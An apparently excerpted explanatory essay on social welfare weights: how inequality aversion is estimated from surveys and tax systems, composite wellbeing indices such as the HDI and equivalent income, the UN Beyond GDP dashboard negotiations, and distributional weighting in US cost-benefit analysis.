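| 5 to 6 | 72 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 |

In a prioritarian function with inequality aversion α, the value of a small gain to someone at satisfaction level u is proportional to 1/u^α. Plotting the logarithm of that value against the logarithm of u therefore gives a straight line with slope −α. Layard and Oparina fitted this line to the seven steps that respondents were free to rate, using a method that estimates the median answer. They found an α of 0.48 (standard error 0.013), which makes the function close to the sum of the square roots of everyone's satisfaction.

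Such a value can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one programme raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another, at the same cost, raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. A government that counts WELLBYs would choose the second, but with the median weights the first is worth more, at 100,000 compared with 75,000.

About 21% of respondents said that the questions made no sense to them at all. Their α was −0.10, probably because they did not know what to do with the dials, since people who struggled tended to give every step about the same value. Taken literally, a negative α means that they gave slightly more weight to people who were already satisfied. Among the 27% who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may be too low as an estimate of what the public wants. This is plausible, but people with more education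 found the questions clearer, so the two groups may also have had different values.

The standard error of 0.013 covers only sampling error. α falls to 0.39 if the fixed first step is included, and rises to 0.62 if the method targets the mean answer. α also depends on where we set the zero of wellbeing. If a life at 2 on the scale were no better than no life at all, and we measured wellbeing from there, the medians in the table would give an α of about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

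The survey may also mix a moral judgement with a judgement about the scale. Layard and Oparina assume the steps are equal, but they told people to use their own understanding of what each level represents, so a utilitarian who saw the lower steps as larger would also have rated them as more important. Since the dial stopped at 100, nobody could say that helping satisfied people was more important than the step from 2 to 3.

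Cooper and colleagues' gambles give a very different result from Layard and Oparina's survey, for the same country and the same scale. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in the survey, but between about 2 and 13 in the gambles, depending on how one combines the participants' answers. The figure of 2 comes from counting a loss four times as much as a gain. Each two-point step is then worth a quarter of the one below it, so the step from 8 to 10 is worth 1.6. A government that took its weights from the gambles would spend almost nothing on people who already rate their lives at 8.

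### Reading the number off the tax system

Surveys would be unnecessary if governments' actions revealed their values. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro, and later Nathaniel Hendren, have worked out what weights would make an existing tax system the best one available. Suppose a higher tax on the rich would cost them £100 but raise only £60 for the poor, because some of the rich would work less or avoid the tax. If the government chooses neither to raise nor to lower the tax, it must value £60 for the poor as much as £100 for the rich. A pound for the rich therefore counts as 0.6 of a pound for the poor.

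The result depends heavily on how the rich would respond. If the tax would raise 80, the same behaviour by the government implies a weight of 0.8. The method also assumes that the government has weighed the options and chosen the best one, but a tax may be left over from an earlier decade or be the result of lobbying. Some tax systems even imply that a gain to certain people makes society worse.

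Capozza and Srinivasan compared their participants' weights with those Hendren found for the United States. The participants' ε was three to six times as high as the one implied by the income tax, and somewhat higher than the one implied by spending programmes. If richer citizens have more influence over taxes, that could account for about half of the gap with the income tax. In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) treat the social welfare function behind a country's taxes and public debt as a combination of groups' views, weighted by their political power. This seems more realistic than assuming that a government has one view, but it makes the result a poor guide to what the government ought to do. If rich people's influence has kept taxes on wealth low, these weights will make those low taxes look right.

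The table converts the estimates for income into the weight of an extra pound or dollar for someone with twice the comparison person's income.

| Source of the estimate | ε | Weight at twice the income |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky transfers | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.93 to 0.71 |
| Capozza and Srinivasan, average | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Comparing whole societies | 1 to over 3 | 0.50 to under 0.13 |
| US income tax | about 0.1 | 0.93 |
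| US spending programmes | about 0.3 | 0.83 |

American officials chose a value of 1.4 for cost-benefit analysis in 2023. This gives a weight of 0.38, which is well outside the range of what people say about transfers but within the range for whole societies.

### People who reject the formula

All these methods fit a formula to people's answers, and some people may not accept the formula. Suppose five people have incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and the person with 7 gives 1 to the person with 4, so that the incomes become 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. Nearly all economists say that inequality has fallen, because they accept the principle that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.34 to 0.33, and Atkinson's index falls for every ε above zero.

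In the 1990s Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell put comparisons like this to students in several countries, and many of them did not agree. Their disagreement is understandable, since the poorest person still has 1 and the richest still has 13, while the person in the middle has fallen further behind the two above. Some students may have been careless, but the disagreement was too common for carelessness to explain it all. If someone judges inequality by how far those at the top have pulled away from everyone else, no value of ε describes her view, and a survey that reports one for her misrepresents it. Many people who object to concentrated wealth may think this way.

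### What a median can justify

Layard and Oparina say that the shape of the social welfare function is an ethical question with no scientific answer, but that political decisions need to take account of public opinion. They prefer the median partly because of how voting works. Suppose citizens had to vote on α, and each had a favourite value and liked other values less the further they were from it. The median favourite would then beat any other value. The median voter and everybody below her would vote for it over a higher value, and she and everybody above her would vote for it over a lower one. Majority voting would therefore settle on one value, whereas it keeps cycling between options when Ana, Ben and Cleo divide 100.

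An official has good reason to consult such surveys. She can't avoid choosing a value for α, because adding up satisfaction without weights means choosing an α of 0. If she picks the number herself, she imposes her own morality on everyone else. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that Samuelson left the welfare function to society, but that general welfare is so vague a concept that economists have invented the function themselves. Surveys at least give them some evidence of people's views. That evidence is more convincing on the direction of the weighting than on its size, since most people in both the British and the American studies gave extra weight to those who were worse off.

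Others think a survey is the wrong place to settle this. *Distributional weighting and welfare-equity tradeoffs* accepts weights that correct for the falling marginal utility of income, because they help measure how much people benefit. But it argues that any further weight for the poor is a moral judgement, which should be left to decision makers who answer to voters. A minister has to defend the choice in public and can lose office over it, whereas a respondent who sets a few dials in a survey faces no such consequences. The minister could still use the survey as evidence of what voters would accept, but she would have to decide whether to count the people to whom the questions made no sense, whose votes would count in an election.

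None of this shows that the median is morally right. If most people believed, like Robbins's visitor, that his caste gets more satisfaction from income, and set their weights accordingly, the median would wrongly favour that caste. Widespread agreement can be evidence, but Condorcet's argument for trusting a large majority doesn't apply to these surveys. He proved that the majority in a large group is almost certainly right if each person is more likely to be right than wrong and people make their mistakes independently. In these surveys, the mistakes are not independent, because a change from gambles to dials moves nearly everyone's answer in the same direction, and asking more people doesn't remove that shared error.

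The median also depends on who is in the population. In Layard and Oparina's survey, α was 0.57 among people who rated their own lives at 3 or 4, but 0.14 among those at 10. It was 0.55 for people under 35 and 0.36 for those aged 55 and over. If many moderately satisfied people became very satisfied and came to think as very satisfied people do now, the median would fall, and official policy would give less weight to helping someone still at 2, although nothing in her life had changed. Democracies often set budgets this way, but it is much harder to believe that what we owe her depends on how satisfied other people are.

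Some answers also depend on factual beliefs. In Costa-Font and Cowell's 2016 survey, people who thought success depends entirely on luck scored 0.28 higher on the 0-to-1 scale than people who thought it depends entirely on effort. If either group is mistaken about how people become rich, its members' answers don't show what they would want if they knew better.

So it would be better to ask people after they have had time to think. Costa-Font and Cowell describe a study by Richard Cookson and colleagues that tried two online lessons, one showing respondents rival points of view and the other showing them what their answers implied. Afterwards, people still gave priority to the health of the poorest fifth over the richest fifth, but by a factor of 2.6 with one lesson and 7 with the other. Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) preregistered a new study in which 2,000 Americans were to answer the same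 questions twice, four weeks apart, some after being prompted to check what their choices would lead to. If answers prove stable, officials will have a better reason to use them. But even if most people prefer an α of 0.5 after careful thought, someone who believes it should be 2 would not have to change her mind without hearing their reasons.

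## National indices and dashboards, and who chooses the weights

An official who has chosen a value for inequality aversion must still decide what to apply it to. If she applies it to income alone, she misses Ben's bad back and Ana's long working hours. To include them, she needs further weights for how much income a year of life or an hour of free time is worth. Economists have been proposing such weights for whole countries since the early 1970s.

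### Adding leisure, subtracting inequality

William Nordhaus and James Tobin published their Measure of Economic Welfare in 1972. *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) describes how the measure added leisure and household work to American consumption and deducted a sum for the unpleasant side of city life. Nordhaus and Tobin also left out spending such as commuting, which Kuznets had called a regrettable necessity.

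Nordhaus and Tobin had the most trouble with leisure. Suppose wages double over thirty years while people work the same hours. A statistician who values leisure at the wage records a large gain, because an hour off now costs twice as much in lost pay, while one who thinks an evening with friends is as good as before records none. Nordhaus and Tobin tried both assumptions, and the growth of welfare depended heavily on which they used because leisure was such a large part of their total. On the assumptions they preferred, welfare per head grew, but more slowly than output per head.

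Their measure still gave a unit of income the same weight whoever received it. In 1976 Sen proposed multiplying mean income μ by one minus the Gini coefficient G:

adjusted income = μ(1 − G)

Adjusted income, μ(1 − G), is the average result of drawing two people at random, possibly the same person twice, and writing down the lower of their incomes. In the ten-person economy where nine people earn 10 and one earns 110, mean income is 20. One draw in a hundred picks the rich person twice, so adjusted income is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 110 = 11. When the nine lose 5% and the tenth gains 10%, mean income rises by 3.25%, but adjusted income falls by 3.5%.

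The weights in this formula depend only on rank. With five people, an extra pound has a weight of 9 if it goes to the poorest, then 7, 5, 3 and 1 for the richest. In a large country, an extra pound for someone in the richest 1% counts about a hundredth as much as a pound for the person in the middle. But the richest person's weight is the same whether they have twice as much as the next person or a thousand times as much, so the formula will not satisfy someone who objects to the size of that gap.

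### A lottery over countries

Jones and Klenow's measure adds life expectancy. They imagine a person called Rawls who will spend their life in one country without knowing whether that life will be rich or poor, busy or leisurely, long or short. They ask what share λ of American consumption would make life as a random American as good as life as a random French person. If λ is 0.9, France's welfare is 90% of America's.

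In the simplest version, a year of life is worth ū + log c + v(ℓ), where c is consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure and ū is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive at all. If the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve with variance σ², the average year in country i is worth

mᵢ = ū + log cᵢ + v(ℓᵢ) − σᵢ²/2

where cᵢ is now mean consumption. Lifetime utility is this figure times life expectancy e, and comparing country i with the United States gives

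log λ = mᵢ(eᵢ − e_US)/e_US + (log cᵢ − log c_US) + (v(ℓᵢ) − v(ℓ_US)) − (σᵢ² − σ²_US)/2

The four terms cover length of life, consumption, leisure and inequality. The inequality term uses the same logarithm as Atkinson's formula with ε = 1, so Jones and Klenow, as utilitarians, count unequal consumption as bad only because marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

In 2005, French GDP per head was 67% of the American figure, and consumption per head, including what the government provided, was 60%. But the French lived longer, about 80 years compared with 77, and worked less, 535 hours per person compared with 877. Consumption was also more equal in France, where the standard deviation of log consumption was 0.42, compared with 0.54 in the United States. By the last term of the formula, that difference is equivalent to about 6% more consumption. Jones and Klenow's full calculation, which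 uses household surveys and also counts unequal leisure, puts French welfare at 92% of American welfare, with longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each adding roughly ten percentage points.

Western Europe's income is 67% of the American level, but its welfare is about 85%. Most developing countries do worse on welfare than on income relative to the United States, because people there die younger and consumption is more unequal. In a summary of the results for 140 countries, the American Economic Association adds that the same is true of oil-rich countries, because their people consume a small part of what the country produces. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew by 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%, mainly because people were living longer. Welfare grew faster than income almost everywhere, with the exception of sub-Saharan Africa.

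Across countries, the correlation between this measure and GDP per head is 0.98, but a correlation that high is easy to get when some countries in the sample are many times richer than others. Among the 13 countries with household data, the median gap between welfare and income was about 35%. GDP is therefore a poor guide to whether people live better in France or in the United States, though it is a good one for countries as far apart in income as France and Malawi.

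The first term of the formula multiplies the difference in life expectancy by mᵢ, the value of a year of life in the country itself. Jones and Klenow estimate that mᵢ is small in the poorest countries, so a life expectancy of 50 years instead of 80 hardly lowers a country's score, a result they call extreme. If they instead calculate how much consumption in the poor country would have to rise to match American life, they value the missing years at the American m, and early death lowers welfare a great deal. They chose the first method because it is more conservative. Both results depend on ū, which cannot be inferred from what people consume, just as satisfaction surveys do not show which score is as bad as no life at all.

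### What Ben would pay to be well

Jones and Klenow apply one set of preferences to everybody, whereas equivalent income, which Fleurbaey has developed with several colleagues, uses each person's own preferences. *Does going beyond income make a difference?* defines equivalent income as a person's actual income minus the money value, to that person, of the loss from not having the best conditions in other parts of life.

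Suppose Ben earns 40,000 a year and has chronic back pain. If he considers being healthy on 28,000 a year as good as his present life, his equivalent income is 28,000. Ana is healthy and earns 30,000, so her equivalent income is 30,000. By this measure, Ben is worse off than Ana even though he earns more.

People find such questions hard, so economists often estimate the answer from satisfaction surveys. If each doubling of income adds 0.3 points of satisfaction and Ben's health costs him L points, then

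equivalent income = income × 2^(−L/0.3)

With L = 0.15, the pain is equivalent to losing half a doubling of income, which reduces his 40,000 to about 28,300. Fleurbaey's general version adds up such losses for any number of parts of life. It needs only the weight of each part relative to income, so it depends less on how people use the scale. If Ben has got used to his pain and rates his life at 9, he ranks among the best off in a satisfaction survey. His equivalent income is still 28,000, as long as he would give up 12,000 a year to be rid of the pain.

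However, small errors in the estimated effect of income on satisfaction can change equivalent incomes a great deal. In the American data, an unemployed person on $54,000 would need another $226,000 to make up for having no job. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, that person's equivalent income is only about $10,400. The figure is so low because money seems to add little satisfaction. If the survey understates the effect of money, for example because some of money's benefit comes through better health, equivalent incomes are too low for everyone who is ill or out of work.

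Someone also has to choose the reference, and the choice can change who counts as worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben are both in middling health, Ana with an income of 30,000 and Ben with 28,000, and Ana minds her health much more. She would accept an income of 18,000 in exchange for full health, and he would accept 25,000, so Ana is worse off if the reference is full health. If the reference is middling health, their equivalent incomes are their actual incomes, and Ben is worse off. Fleurbaey recommends "good" or "normal" values as the reference, so that the measure shows how far people fall short of them. That works for health, but it is less clear what number of children is normal, or how much time at work.

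### Europe and the United States

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has compared the European Union with the United States using equivalent income and two other measures. *A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic* (Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU did better on all three since 2010, although its GDP grew more slowly.

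| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of GDP per head, 2010 to 2023 | 17% | 25% |
| Index of present wellbeing, change | +9.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Index including sustainability and inequality, change | +4.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Life satisfaction, 2010 and 2023 | 6.43 and 6.58 | 7.27 and 6.72 |

The broader index combines 42 indicators. As the JRC explains, the researchers placed each indicator on a scale from the worst to the best value in their sample of countries, averaged the indicators within six components, and took the geometric mean of the six. This method gives every component the same role, so an indicator counts for less when more indicators share its component. If the researchers had added three more indicators of pollution, for example, each existing pollution indicator would have counted for less, even if their view of the importance of clean air had stayed the same.

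The equivalent-income comparison is easier to interpret. In 2022 average income was nearly 30% higher in the United States than in the EU, but the Atkinson index of inequality was 0.36 in the United States and 0.18 in the EU. If we set average income at 100 in the EU and 130 in the United States, the equal incomes that would be as good as the actual distributions are 82 and 83, so inequality alone nearly closes the gap. Americans also lived two and a half years less on average, and their ages at death varied more, which puts the EU ahead. Benczur and colleagues date the reversal to around 2010, even with moderate inequality aversion, and call the measure experimental.

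However, their result seems to depend on which measure of income is used. Net disposable income was about 50% higher in the United States than in the EU. If the same Atkinson indices applied to it, the figures would be 82 for the EU and 96 for the United States, and the comparison would depend on how much Americans' shorter lives should count. In *Beyond GDP and life expectancy*, an earlier paper behind this part of the work, Da Costa (2025) claims only that a broader measure reduces or eliminates the American lead.

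The United States was also still ahead in life satisfaction in 2023, and far ahead on what the researchers call resources for the future, which include capital stocks and education. Methods with quite different weaknesses agree that Europe has gained on the United States since 2010, so the evidence for that is fairly good. The evidence that Europeans are now better off overall is weaker and depends on the weights.

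### The price of a year in the Human Development Index

The best-known rival to GDP is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It has three parts. The health part H places life expectancy on a scale from 20 years (0) to 85 years (1). The education part E averages the schooling adults have had, out of 15 years, with the schooling children can expect, out of 18. The income part Y places the logarithm of national income per head between $100 and $75,000, after adjusting for differences in prices. Since 2010 the index has been the geometric mean of the three:

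HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3)

The Human Development Index has been a geometric mean since 2010. Before that it was a simple average, so a country could fully offset very poor schools with high income. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same simple average as one with 0.7 in each, but its geometric mean is only 0.62.

The formula implies a price for a year of life. In a poor country with an income of $1,000 per head and a life expectancy of 60, losing a year of life expectancy lowers H by a fortieth, because the scale starts at 20. To keep the index unchanged, income has to rise by about 6%, or $61 per head. In a rich country with an income of $60,000 per head and a life expectancy of 80, income has to rise by 11%, or nearly $6,900 per head, to offset the same loss. The index therefore values a year of life more than a hundred times as highly in the rich country.

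In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, pointed out that a poor country's HDI could rise while its health system collapsed, if its economy grew even slowly. He also thought the index valued schooling far too highly compared with what extra schooling adds to people's earnings. Jones and Klenow cite his more general complaint about "mashup indices", which combine whatever data are available without a theory of how they fit together.

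Defenders can reply that $61 is a lot of money to someone who lives on $1,000. This answers part of the criticism, since any measure that gives extra weight to the incomes of the poor will put a low dollar value on everything else they have. It does not explain why a year of life is worth 6% of income in the poor country and 11% in the rich one. With a simple average and the same scales, it would be worth about 11% in both. The geometric mean gives more weight to lower scores, and the poor country's income score is lower than its health score. As a result, the change meant to stop countries from neglecting health made health count for less in countries like this one.

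The index gives its three parts equal weight, but the value of a year of life also depends on where the health scale starts. Somebody had to choose that starting point, though hardly anyone who reads the rankings knows it. If the scale started at 40 years instead of 20, the weights would still be equal, but the value of a year in the poor country would roughly double.

The HDI also uses national averages, so it rises when the richest 1% earn more and nobody else does. The Development Programme publishes a second version that lowers each of the three parts to account for inequality, using Atkinson's formula with ε = 1. Even that version cannot show whether the same people are poor, ill and unschooled. Suppose half the people in a town have no clean water and half have no schooling. Whether these are the same people matters a great deal, but it doesn't affect either average.

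### Thirty-one indicators and no headline

In 2009 a commission set up by the French president and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended shifting official statistics from production towards wellbeing. The commission wrote that large dashboards lack the attraction of "a single headline figure", and that people who build composite indices explain their weights openly but seldom justify what the weights imply. It asked statistical offices to publish enough data for others to build several indices, including equivalent income.

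Seventeen years later, the United Nations faced the same choice. Its member states had asked for a limited number of indicators to go beyond GDP, and in May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, with Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs and Stiglitz among the members. The group's *Counting What Counts*, published in May 2026, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, almost half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals.

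| Part of the dashboard | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, Gini index, poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

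Unlike GDP, the dashboard shows governments wealth concentration alongside income. But if the top 1% own more this year and healthy life expectancy has also risen, readers have to decide whether the country is doing better. The group acknowledges this. People it consulted also said that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default, and the group notes that several indicators currently arrive two to four years late.

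Its members discussed adding a headline number but could not agree on one. They point out that combining income and inequality requires a judgement about inequality aversion, and that there is "no universally agreed method for aggregation". This lack of agreement does not justify using mean income instead, because mean income assumes no inequality aversion (ε = 0), a value that the surveys suggest most people reject.

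The group describes two options as illustrations. The first adjusts household disposable income for inequality. A country with less inequality than the global median in a base year would get a higher figure than its actual income, and a more unequal one would get a lower figure. If I is the country's Atkinson index and I* the reference, one way to write this is

adjusted income = mean income × (1 − I)/(1 − I*)

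Dividing by the same (1 − I*) for every country cannot change the ranking, which is the same as the ranking by Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent. The reference value I* only makes the result look more like an ordinary income figure.

The choice of inequality measure matters more. The group mentions the Gini coefficient, the Atkinson index, the income share of the richest 1% and ratios between income groups as if any of them might do. Suppose the top fifth of a country receives 45% of all income and gains 10%, while everyone else's income stays the same. Mean income rises by 4.5%, and with the Gini or Atkinson adjustment, the headline figure also rises, though by less. If statisticians instead divide mean income by the ratio of the top fifth's income to the bottom fifth's, that ratio rises by 10% and the headline figure falls by 5%, although nobody has lost any money. Some people will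 think the fall is right because they regard a widening gap as bad in itself, but anyone who applies the Pareto principle to incomes will think it is a mistake. Statisticians can't settle this moral disagreement by picking the ratio with the best data.

The second option takes the adjusted income and reduces it further when a country falls short of a benchmark in health, environmental quality or another area. It resembles equivalent income calculated for a whole country, and has the same problem with reference values. Because the adjustment can only lower the score, a country already above the life expectancy benchmark would get no credit for raising life expectancy by another five years.

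Both options start from income, and neither necessarily includes wealth. Under the first, wealth could become much more unequal without changing a country's headline figure, if incomes stayed the same.

### Who should set the weights

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes several sources for weights. Statisticians can derive them from the data, for example by giving more weight to indicators that tend to move together. But the fact that incomes and broadband connections rise together doesn't show that broadband matters, so this method is less neutral than it looks. Statisticians can also make all the weights equal, which the group calls transparent but "essentially arbitrary". They can ask experts or hold public consultations, though the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers phrase the questions. Or they can estimate the weights from people's preferences, as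 equivalent income does.

People's own preferences seem the best source for deciding how much health is worth compared with income, because Ben knows more about his back than a committee does. But preferences don't show how much a gain to Ben should count against a loss to Ana. Officials still need a value of ε for that, and if they take it from surveys, they are using the median answer to settle a moral question.

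Other proposals leave less to preferences. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, propose combining an improved version of GDP with an index of living standards into a measure called gross national sustainable development. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes the living standards index as showing how the median household lives. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give GDP in the combined measure.

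### Does every dashboard contain an index?

Fleurbaey, who advised the UN group on headline indicators, argued in January 2026 that the choice between a dashboard and a single number is false. If a minister uses a dashboard to make consistent decisions, those decisions must reflect some ranking of its possible readings, and a numerical index can represent that ranking. If statisticians refuse to publish an index, she has to make up her own, which nobody else can inspect.

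Suppose she approves a clinic in the north that adds a year to people's lives for 300 per head, and rejects one in the south that would do the same for as many people at 200 per head. She has no special reason to favour the north, so she could have gained the same health for less money by choosing the south. To avoid this waste, she has to value a year of life at roughly the same amount each time, and that amount is a weight, whether or not she has written it down.

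This seems right for one person making repeated choices, but consistency only requires a ranking, which is less than most people mean by weights. A minister might insist that murders must not rise and compare incomes only among the policies that meet this condition. Her decisions would be consistent, but no amount of income could make up for an extra murder, so there is no exchange rate for an index to reveal. An index could still number a finite list of her options from worst to best, but a reader would learn little from the numbers about why she ranked them that way.

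The argument is weaker for a government with many members. Ana, Ben and Cleo can each have a consistent ranking and still vote in a cycle. A parliament that reads the same dashboard may do the same, in which case it has no hidden index to publish. Also, not everyone uses a dashboard to rank whole societies. A health ministry that notices more babies with low birth weight can look for the cause without deciding how birth weight compares with trust in the civil service.

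Fleurbaey also argues that one should choose the index first and derive the dashboard from it, because a list of domains that everyone can accept usually includes everything that anyone thought relevant. Starting from individual lives also preserves information that a dashboard of averages loses, such as whether the people without clean water are the ones without schooling. The UN group tried to address this by including an index of multidimensional poverty, which records people who are deprived in several ways. But that index covers only the poor, and the other indicators still describe different aspects of a country without connecting them to the same people.

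### One index for each school of thought

Fleurbaey accepts that people will never agree on a single index, and proposes publishing one for every reasonable school of thought. There would be at least four, each with its own dashboard. An egalitarian or prioritarian index would measure people's living conditions and favour the worst off. A utilitarian one would add up subjective wellbeing. A meritocratic one would replace each person's result with the average for people from the same background, so that only gaps between backgrounds would matter. A libertarian one would use the share of market income that people keep after tax.

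Four hypothetical people, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, have market incomes of 10, 40, 40 and 110. Ana and Ben have poor parents, while Cleo and Dan have rich ones. The government can do nothing, take 14 from Dan to give Ana 6 (the other 8 is lost in the transfer), or tax Cleo and Dan 10% for training that raises Ben's pay to 60 but does nothing for Ana. The table uses simple versions of the four indices. The egalitarian's is based on the worst-off person, the meritocrat's on the worst-off group, and the utilitarian's on the geometric mean of incomes, assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income.

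| | Nothing | Transfer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 50 | 48 | 51 |
| Utilitarian | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Meritocratic | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Libertarian (lowest share kept) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The utilitarian and the egalitarian choose the transfer, the meritocrat chooses the training, and the libertarian would rather do nothing. If a government published only mean income, the case for training would seem neutral. Publishing all five rows would let voters see that the choice depends on whether Ana's poverty matters more than Ben's lack of opportunity, and whether either justifies taxing Dan.

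Somebody still has to decide which schools of thought are reasonable. Fleurbaey would exclude views that are inconsistent or rest on abhorrent principles such as racism, which is easy to accept, but the remaining views may not all fit into four indices. Dan would score a perfect 1.00 even if he had stolen his money, yet many libertarians would then object to his keeping all of it, because they care about how he got it. Fleurbaey concedes that it is debatable whether libertarianism belongs in this framework. Some people who filled in Amiel and Cowell's questionnaires did not accept the principle behind most measures of inequality, and none of the four indices represents their view.

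The number of indices would also grow. Fleurbaey's formulas for every school except the utilitarian include a value of inequality aversion, and he suggests using a range of values. With three values for each of those three schools, there would be ten numbers instead of four, and governments could advertise whichever had gone up. But they can do this even more easily with the dashboard's 31 indicators, and each of Fleurbaey's numbers at least comes with a stated reason why it should matter. His proposal seems better than the dashboard for arguing about values. The dashboard is still easier to produce, because many countries have no regular data on what people would give up for better health or on what their parents earned.

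### The talks at the United Nations

The expert group could only make recommendations. Member states began their own negotiations in May 2026, and they welcomed the report but raised concerns about missing data and the cost of collecting it. At a July meeting reported by IISD, George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme recalled that some people had hoped the group would propose a single index, and he suggested that one could still evolve later. The United Nations University considers headline indices critical because a broad, fragmented set of indicators tends to become a secondary priority and fail to steer decisions.

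Spain, which was leading the talks, collected more than 160 submissions over the summer and on 4 September circulated a paper on the main elements of an agreement. According to the United Nations (2026), the emerging approach is a limited set of internationally comparable indicators that each country can adapt. Participants remained divided over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single composite index.

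The talks, led by Spain and Malaysia, resumed on 10 November and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. By early December, member states had not adopted one, so they had not agreed on the dashboard or any set of weights. Some governments are going ahead without an agreement. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain tracks 59 wellbeing indicators of its own choosing.

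## When governments put weights into cost-benefit analysis

Officials also have to compare people's gains and losses when they decide on a single road, flood barrier or pollution limit. They usually do this with cost-benefit analysis. An analyst estimates the most each person would pay for the benefits (their "willingness to pay"), adds up these amounts and subtracts the costs. If the result is positive, the proposal passes.

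Suppose a city is considering flood barriers for two neighbourhoods with 10,000 households each. Households in Riverside have incomes of $25,000 and would each pay $50 for protection. Households in Hillside have incomes of $200,000 and would each pay $200. Each barrier costs $1 million. The Hillside barrier passes a cost-benefit test because its benefits total $2 million, while the Riverside barrier fails with benefits of only $500,000. Yet a Riverside household would give up 0.2% of its income for the barrier, and a Hillside household only 0.1%. The Hillside barrier passes because residents there have more money, so the result is weak evidence of where a flood would do more harm.

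Cordes (2026) points out in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that standard cost-benefit analysis gives every dollar the same weight, whoever receives it. A positive total means the winners could compensate the losers, as the Kaldor-Hicks test requires, but nobody checks whether they do.

### The American formula

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal regulation, allowed a different method. Under OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), its guidance on analysing regulations, agencies could multiply each income group's benefits and costs by a distributional weight:

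wᵢ = (yᵢ / y_med)^(−1.4)

Here yᵢ is the group's median income after taxes and government benefits, and y_med is the median for the whole country. The 1.4 corresponds to ε in Atkinson's formula. OMB presented it as an estimate of how fast the marginal utility of income falls, so the weights are utilitarian and give no extra priority to the worse off.

The table assumes a median household income of $75,000, close to the American figure for 2022. The last column shows what the weights would be with an ε of 1.

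| Household income | Weight (ε = 1.4) | Weight (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| $50,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| $75,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $100,000 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| $400,000 | just under 0.10 | 0.19 |
| $1 million | under 0.03 | 0.08 |

The difference between the two columns matters. Suppose every household owns a house worth one year's income. With an ε of 1, each house has the same weighted value, $75,000. With an ε of 1.4, the weighted value is about $116,000 for the $25,000 house and about $27,000 for the $1 million house. So choosing 1.4 implies that losing a year's income is worse for a poor family than for a rich one. OMB considered six kinds of evidence before settling on 1.4 but did not explain how it combined them, so other economists can't repeat the calculation.

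We can now go back to the two flood barriers. The result depends on who pays for them.

| Net benefit | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | −$0.5 million | +$1.0 million |
| Weights, taxpayers with median incomes pay | +$1.3 million | −$0.5 million |
| Weights, the residents themselves pay | −$2.3 million | +$0.3 million |

OMB warned agencies that the incomes of the people who bear the costs can greatly influence the result. If taxpayers with median incomes pay, their costs have a weight of 1, and the weights reverse both decisions. If the residents pay for their own barrier, their costs and benefits have the same weight, so neither decision changes. This seems right, because Riverside's households would each be paying $100 for something worth $50 to them, which is a bad deal at any income.

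When taxpayers pay, the Riverside barrier passes at any ε above about 0.63, and the Hillside barrier fails at any ε above about 0.71. Surveys that ask people about leaky transfers mostly give an ε below these values, and surveys that ask them to compare whole societies give one above them. An official could therefore defend either barrier with evidence of what the public wants.

OMB did not require agencies to use the weights. An agency could make the weighted total its main estimate or a supplementary one, as long as it also reported the ordinary total. But nothing in the formula prevented an agency from using weights only when they favored a project it wanted to approve.

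### Whether cash would do more

The main economic objection is that cash is a cheaper way to help poor people. The Riverside barrier costs taxpayers $1 million and is worth $500,000 to the residents. If the city gave the residents $750,000 in cash instead, they would be $250,000 better off than with the barrier, and taxpayers would save $250,000. Collecting taxes and paying out money also have costs, but cash is still better as long as more than half of what taxpayers give up reaches the residents.

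Defenders of weights reply that governments rarely pay the cash. An agency that builds flood barriers usually has no power to send people money, and the legislature that does is unlikely to use it for Riverside. If the only real options are the barrier and nothing, it doesn't help the residents that cash would have been better. Relying on hypothetical payments is also the weakness of the compensation test, and it seems odd to repeat it here. Still, the objection limits what weights can justify. If a government can transfer money, and it costs taxpayers $1.50 to get $1 to a poor household, it should not spend $2 on a project that is worth $1 to that household, whatever the weights are.

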